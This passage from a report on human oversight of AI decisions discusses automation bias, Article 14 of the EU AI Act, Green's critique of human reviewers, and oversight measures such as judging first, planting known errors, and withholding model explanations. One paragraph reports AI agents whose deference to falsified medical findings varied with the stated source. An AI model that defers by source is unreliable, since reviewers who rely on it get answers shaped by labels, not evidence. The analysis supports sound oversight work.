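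Participants agreed most with the statement that the advisor should justify the advice. They expected this slightly less of the AI advisor than of the human one (by 0.17 points on a seven-point scale), and the difference was not significant when the AI or human made the decision instead of advising. So people want reasons from a machine almost as much as from a judge, and a court that uses a tool that can't give any would fail to meet that expectation.

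Lima and colleagues asked about the advisor, not the judge who took the advice. Myers and Everett asked about the person who follows moral advice, and their participants blamed that person somewhat more when the advisor was an AI. Reviewers who expect such blame could check the AI's reasoning more carefully, or they could protect themselves by overruling it more often, whether or not it is wrong.

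### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will soon require providers of "high-risk" AI systems to ensure that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page). High-risk systems include certain safety-related products and systems used in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings.

The provider, the company that supplies the system, must enable the people assigned to oversight to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

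- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition at a distance, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where the law considers it disproportionate.

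These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law from July 2026, set new dates for Article 14. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their area of use, such as education, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The amendment also softened a separate duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, and now have to take measures to support that understanding.

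Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first rule of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They see a mismatch because the provider has the duty to enable awareness of automation bias, but the bias also depends on conditions in the organisation that uses the system. That organisation must choose competent overseers under another article, but it does not share the awareness duty. For example, a provider could put a clear warning on every screen, and the employer could still give each reviewer 30 seconds per case.

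They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because proving that a reviewer relied too much on a system requires knowing what an unbiased decision would have been. Proving this is hardest for moral judgments, which rarely have an agreed right answer.

### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made by an algorithm alone, some require that a person keep discretion, and some require "meaningful" oversight, in which the person understands the algorithm, can override it and considers all the relevant information. Green argues that all of them assume abilities that people mostly lack.

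A rule against fully automated decisions is easy to satisfy by having someone approve every output. Letting people override recommendations does not help if they override the correct ones. Automation bias can also undermine meaningful oversight. Green cites evidence that this bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify the machine's work. That evidence bears directly on Article 14, which relies on people being aware of the bias.

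Green also claims that these policies do harm, because they make a flawed algorithm seem safe to adopt and shift blame from the agency's leaders to frontline staff. In one example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score when sentencing, provided that the score did not determine the sentence. The court upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green objects that a score can improve sentences only by influencing them, so there is no point in consulting one that changes nothing.

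Green would require an agency to write a justification for using an algorithm, including evidence that the planned oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. If an algorithm needs frequent correction, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

De-Arteaga and colleagues had drawn a more favourable conclusion about reviewers. They argue that designers should help people catch errors, because every statistical tool makes mistakes and can break down. They found that giving staff the autonomy to contradict the tool reduced the effects of the fault in Allegheny County. Green acknowledges their finding but considers it outweighed by other evidence. To improve oversight, Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards for the AI Act refer to current research on automation bias. They also ask whether the law should regulate the bias itself instead of only requiring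 awareness of it.

Green is right that nobody should assume oversight works, but the evidence doesn't support giving up on reviewers in general. Hotline staff with independent information corrected many wrong scores, and the lung pathologists adopted few of the model's errors. Green's demand for evidence seems the most useful part of the proposal, because an agency can test its own reviewers on its own cases. The main evidence concerns scores and predictions rather than written arguments, which give a reviewer more to check but can also be more persuasive than a number.

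### Hiding the source

An organisation could remove label effects by not telling reviewers whether a person or an AI wrote a decision. This would be most useful where reviewers see both kinds of work, since readers were lenient toward fallacies labelled as human. Hiding the source would do little to stop reviewers from following bad advice, because people in the experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc and by Gaube and colleagues followed wrong or doubtful advice about equally under either label.

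Reviewers would also lose information they may need. Someone who knows that a model changes its verdict when a story is told from another point of view can check for this only if they know which decisions are the model's. Article 14 expects overseers to watch for a system's known limitations, which they can't do if they don't know that the system produced a decision. As a compromise, reviewers could rate the reasoning first, then learn the source before deciding whether to approve the decision.

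Replacing human reviewers with AI ones might not remove the problem. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* reports a small test of AI agents that had to defend or revise a position after receiving false findings. Their deference depended on the stated source, although the comparison was less clean than the one with doctors.

### Recording one's own judgment first

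Reviewers could also write down their own decision before they see the AI's. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 medical trial that compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion (the team was led by a different Everett from the one in the trust experiments). Both arrangements improved doctors' diagnoses compared with conventional resources. Doctors who judged first therefore still benefited from the AI, but this overall result does not show whether judging first helped them reject wrong advice.

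Asking reviewers to commit to their own judgment before they see a recommendation may reduce overreliance on it. *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024) cites a 2021 study, *To Trust or to Think*, which concluded that "cognitive forcing", or making people think before they can rely on the AI, can have this effect. But committing early doesn't fully protect against overreliance. The doctors who diagnosed rare blood diseases had already answered once before they saw the LLM's response, and participants in the laptop experiments gave their own view before an AI's recommendation changed it.

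The main drawback of having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's recommendation is the time it takes. They have to work through the whole case, so the AI saves much less labour. A reviewer who has committed to an answer may also defend it against good advice. An organisation could limit the extra work by requiring a first judgment only in a random sample of cases. It would then have a record of how often the AI changed a reviewer's mind, and experts could check whether those changes were for the better.

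### Planting known errors

The mammogram experiment shows how planted errors can reveal how often reviewers catch mistakes, which ordinary records would not show. An organisation could do the same by adding decisions it knows are flawed to a reviewer's normal work. It would also have to count how many sound decisions the reviewer rejects, to tell careful reviewers from harsh ones.

Reliably estimating how often a reviewer catches errors requires planting many of them. If a reviewer catches 6 out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 26% to 88%. With 60 out of 100, it runs from about 50% to 70%. Ten planted errors are enough to identify a reviewer who approves everything, but too few to rank two careful reviewers.

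Planting errors in live cases can be dangerous. De-Arteaga and colleagues say it would be unethical to study hotline staff by deliberately giving them wrong scores. Using closed cases avoids that risk, but reviewers may be more careful if they know they are being tested. Frequent planted errors could also make them more suspicious of the AI than its real error rate justifies.

In moral reasoning, the planted flaw could be a false statement about the case file, a recognised fallacy, or a reason that contradicts the decision it should support. Controversial verdicts can't serve as planted flaws, so this method can measure only part of what a reviewer of moral decisions does.

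### Showing or withholding the model's reasons

Explanations have often failed to help people catch errors. Green cites studies in which explanations did not help people use algorithmic predictions, and others in which they increased trust in wrong recommendations. Showing people how a model worked also made them worse at detecting its mistakes. *AI Consilium* describes two medical studies with similar results. In one, visual explanations did not eliminate the harm from systematically biased AI recommendations. In the other, written explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

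An explanation gives a reviewer more chances to find a mistake, but it also makes the answer look better supported and may leave out what actually influenced the model. Withholding the explanation doesn't guarantee that the reviewer will judge independently. In some experiments on moral advice, recommendations were about as persuasive without reasons as with them.

Withholding the model's reasons also has drawbacks. Lima and colleagues found that people expect justifications from AI advisors, and a person who loses a benefit or stays in jail needs to know the grounds in order to challenge them. Reviewers whose job is to assess the reasoning need to see it, but the organisation can still control when they do. They could read the case file and note the facts that matter before opening the model's reasons, which would make it easier to notice a false claim or a missing consideration. They would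 need access to the original file, as the hotline staff had, and enough time to read it.
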